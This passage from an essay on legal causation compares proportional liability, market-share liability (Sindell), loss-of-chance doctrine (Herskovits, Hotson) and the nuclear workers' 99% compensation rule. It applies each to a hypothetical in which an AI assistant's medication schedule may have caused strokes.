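When q is 2.5%, both sides equal 50 strokes, or $5 million. If a schedule reduced strokes overall, the company would pay nothing, even if the schedule had caused some, and so would have no reason to withdraw it.

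Individual claimants fare worse. If the schedule caused 50 of the 300 strokes, those 50 patients receive a sixth of what they lost, and the other 250 receive the same fraction for strokes it didn't cause. Costs could also rise, because a risk ratio of 1.05 would give every exposed and injured person a claim worth about 5% of the damages, which legal fees could easily exceed.

A court also needs q to apply proportional liability. Each error of 0.1 percentage points in q changes every award by about $3,300. If the court used the raw risk ratio, it would assume a q of 1%, and if the true figure were 2.5%, it would charge the company $20 million instead of $5 million. Under the ordinary rule, the same error would cost the company $30 million, so proportional liability reduces the overcharge but doesn't eliminate it.

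Market-share liability also divides damages, but it deals with uncertainty about which company made the harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken DES in pregnancy couldn't find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each sued manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer proved it hadn't made the pills. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. This was fair because the pills had the same formula, and the women didn't need to know more about sales than the companies did.

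The stroke claimant knows from a chat log which assistant wrote the schedule. Market share might matter to a patient who used two assistants and deleted both chats, but the assistants' answers wouldn't be interchangeable the way DES pills were. Suppose the first assistant has 60% of the market and writes the dangerous schedule in 90% of test runs, while the second has 40% and writes it in 5%. The first would then write about 96% of the dangerous schedules, well above its market share. Neither its market share nor its share of dangerous schedules shows whether the patient would have had the stroke without any schedule.

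### Paying for a lost chance

Loss of chance began mainly as a remedy for patients who were already ill. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so the claim would have failed the ordinary test, but Washington's Supreme Court allowed it. English law is more restrictive. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and the trial judge awarded him a quarter of his damages because prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of recovery. The House of Lords overturned the award because his fall had probably already damaged the hip beyond repair.

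Massachusetts subtracts the patient's chance of survival after the mistake from the chance before it and multiplies the difference by the full damages. In *Herskovits*, where a delay reduced the chance from 39% to 25%, this formula would give 14% of full damages. But the formula ignores the fact that the patient has died. Among patients who die after such a delay, at least 19% (1 − 61/75) would otherwise have survived.

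For a rare injury, the difference is large. The schedule reduced the average patient's chance of avoiding a stroke from 97.5% to 97%, so the formula awards 0.5% of the damages, or $500, to a person whose probability of necessity is at least 17%. If q were 1%, it would award $2,000 when that probability is at least 67%. The $500 would make sense if the company paid it to all 10,000 recipients, for a total of $5 million again, but courts usually compensate only injured people.

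Supporters say that loss of chance gives doctors a financial reason to take care with patients whose prospects are poor. The objection that it is unfair to defendants is strongest where courts award a share to claimants below 50% but full damages to those above it. Defendants then pay too much on average, because courts don't reduce the awards in the stronger cases. American courts have also mostly confined the doctrine to medical malpractice, so it may not reach the maker of an AI assistant. Measuring the lost chance also requires q, as proportional liability does.

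### The nuclear workers' 99% rule

A scheme for American nuclear weapons workers deliberately resolves doubt in the claimant's favour. Under a law passed in 2000, the federal government pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers whose cancer was "at least as likely as not" caused by radiation at work. Officials estimate each worker's dose, and software converts it into a risk ratio and calculates the probability of causation as 1 − 1/(risk ratio). The software repeats the calculation many times, varying the dose and other uncertain inputs. The worker qualifies if the 99th percentile of the results is at least 50%, which means that only 1% of the results need to reach that level.

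Suppose the middle estimate is that radiation raised a worker's cancer risk by 20%. The probability of causation is then 1 − 1/1.2, or 17%, the same as for the stroke claimant. If that 20% is uncertain by a factor of two (a geometric standard deviation of 2), the upper 99% limit for the extra risk is about five times as high, or 100%. The probability at that limit is 50%, and the worker is paid. If the uncertainty is only a factor of 1.5, the probability at the limit is 34%, and the worker is not paid. So of two workers with the same middle estimate, the one with the poorer dose records is more likely to be paid.

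It is fair for the government to bear the burden of this uncertainty, because it ran the weapons programme and often failed to keep proper records. For some groups whose doses nobody can reconstruct accurately, the scheme skips the calculation and pays for any of 22 listed cancers. Taxpayers therefore compensate many people whose cancer had another cause. At a true probability of 17%, radiation caused only about one in six of the cancers they pay for. The scheme offers little deterrence because the money comes from the public, but it spares sick workers a lawsuit.

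The calculation also starts from estimated cancer risks, drawn largely from studies of atomic bomb survivors, whose doses depended mainly on where they were when the bomb exploded. The 99% limit allows for uncertainty in those estimates, but the formula still treats the excess share as the probability of causation. Applied to the strokes, the same rule would pay all 300 patients if there were at least a 1% chance that q was below 1.5%. Since q has not been measured, experts would have to judge that chance, and few could honestly put it below 1%.
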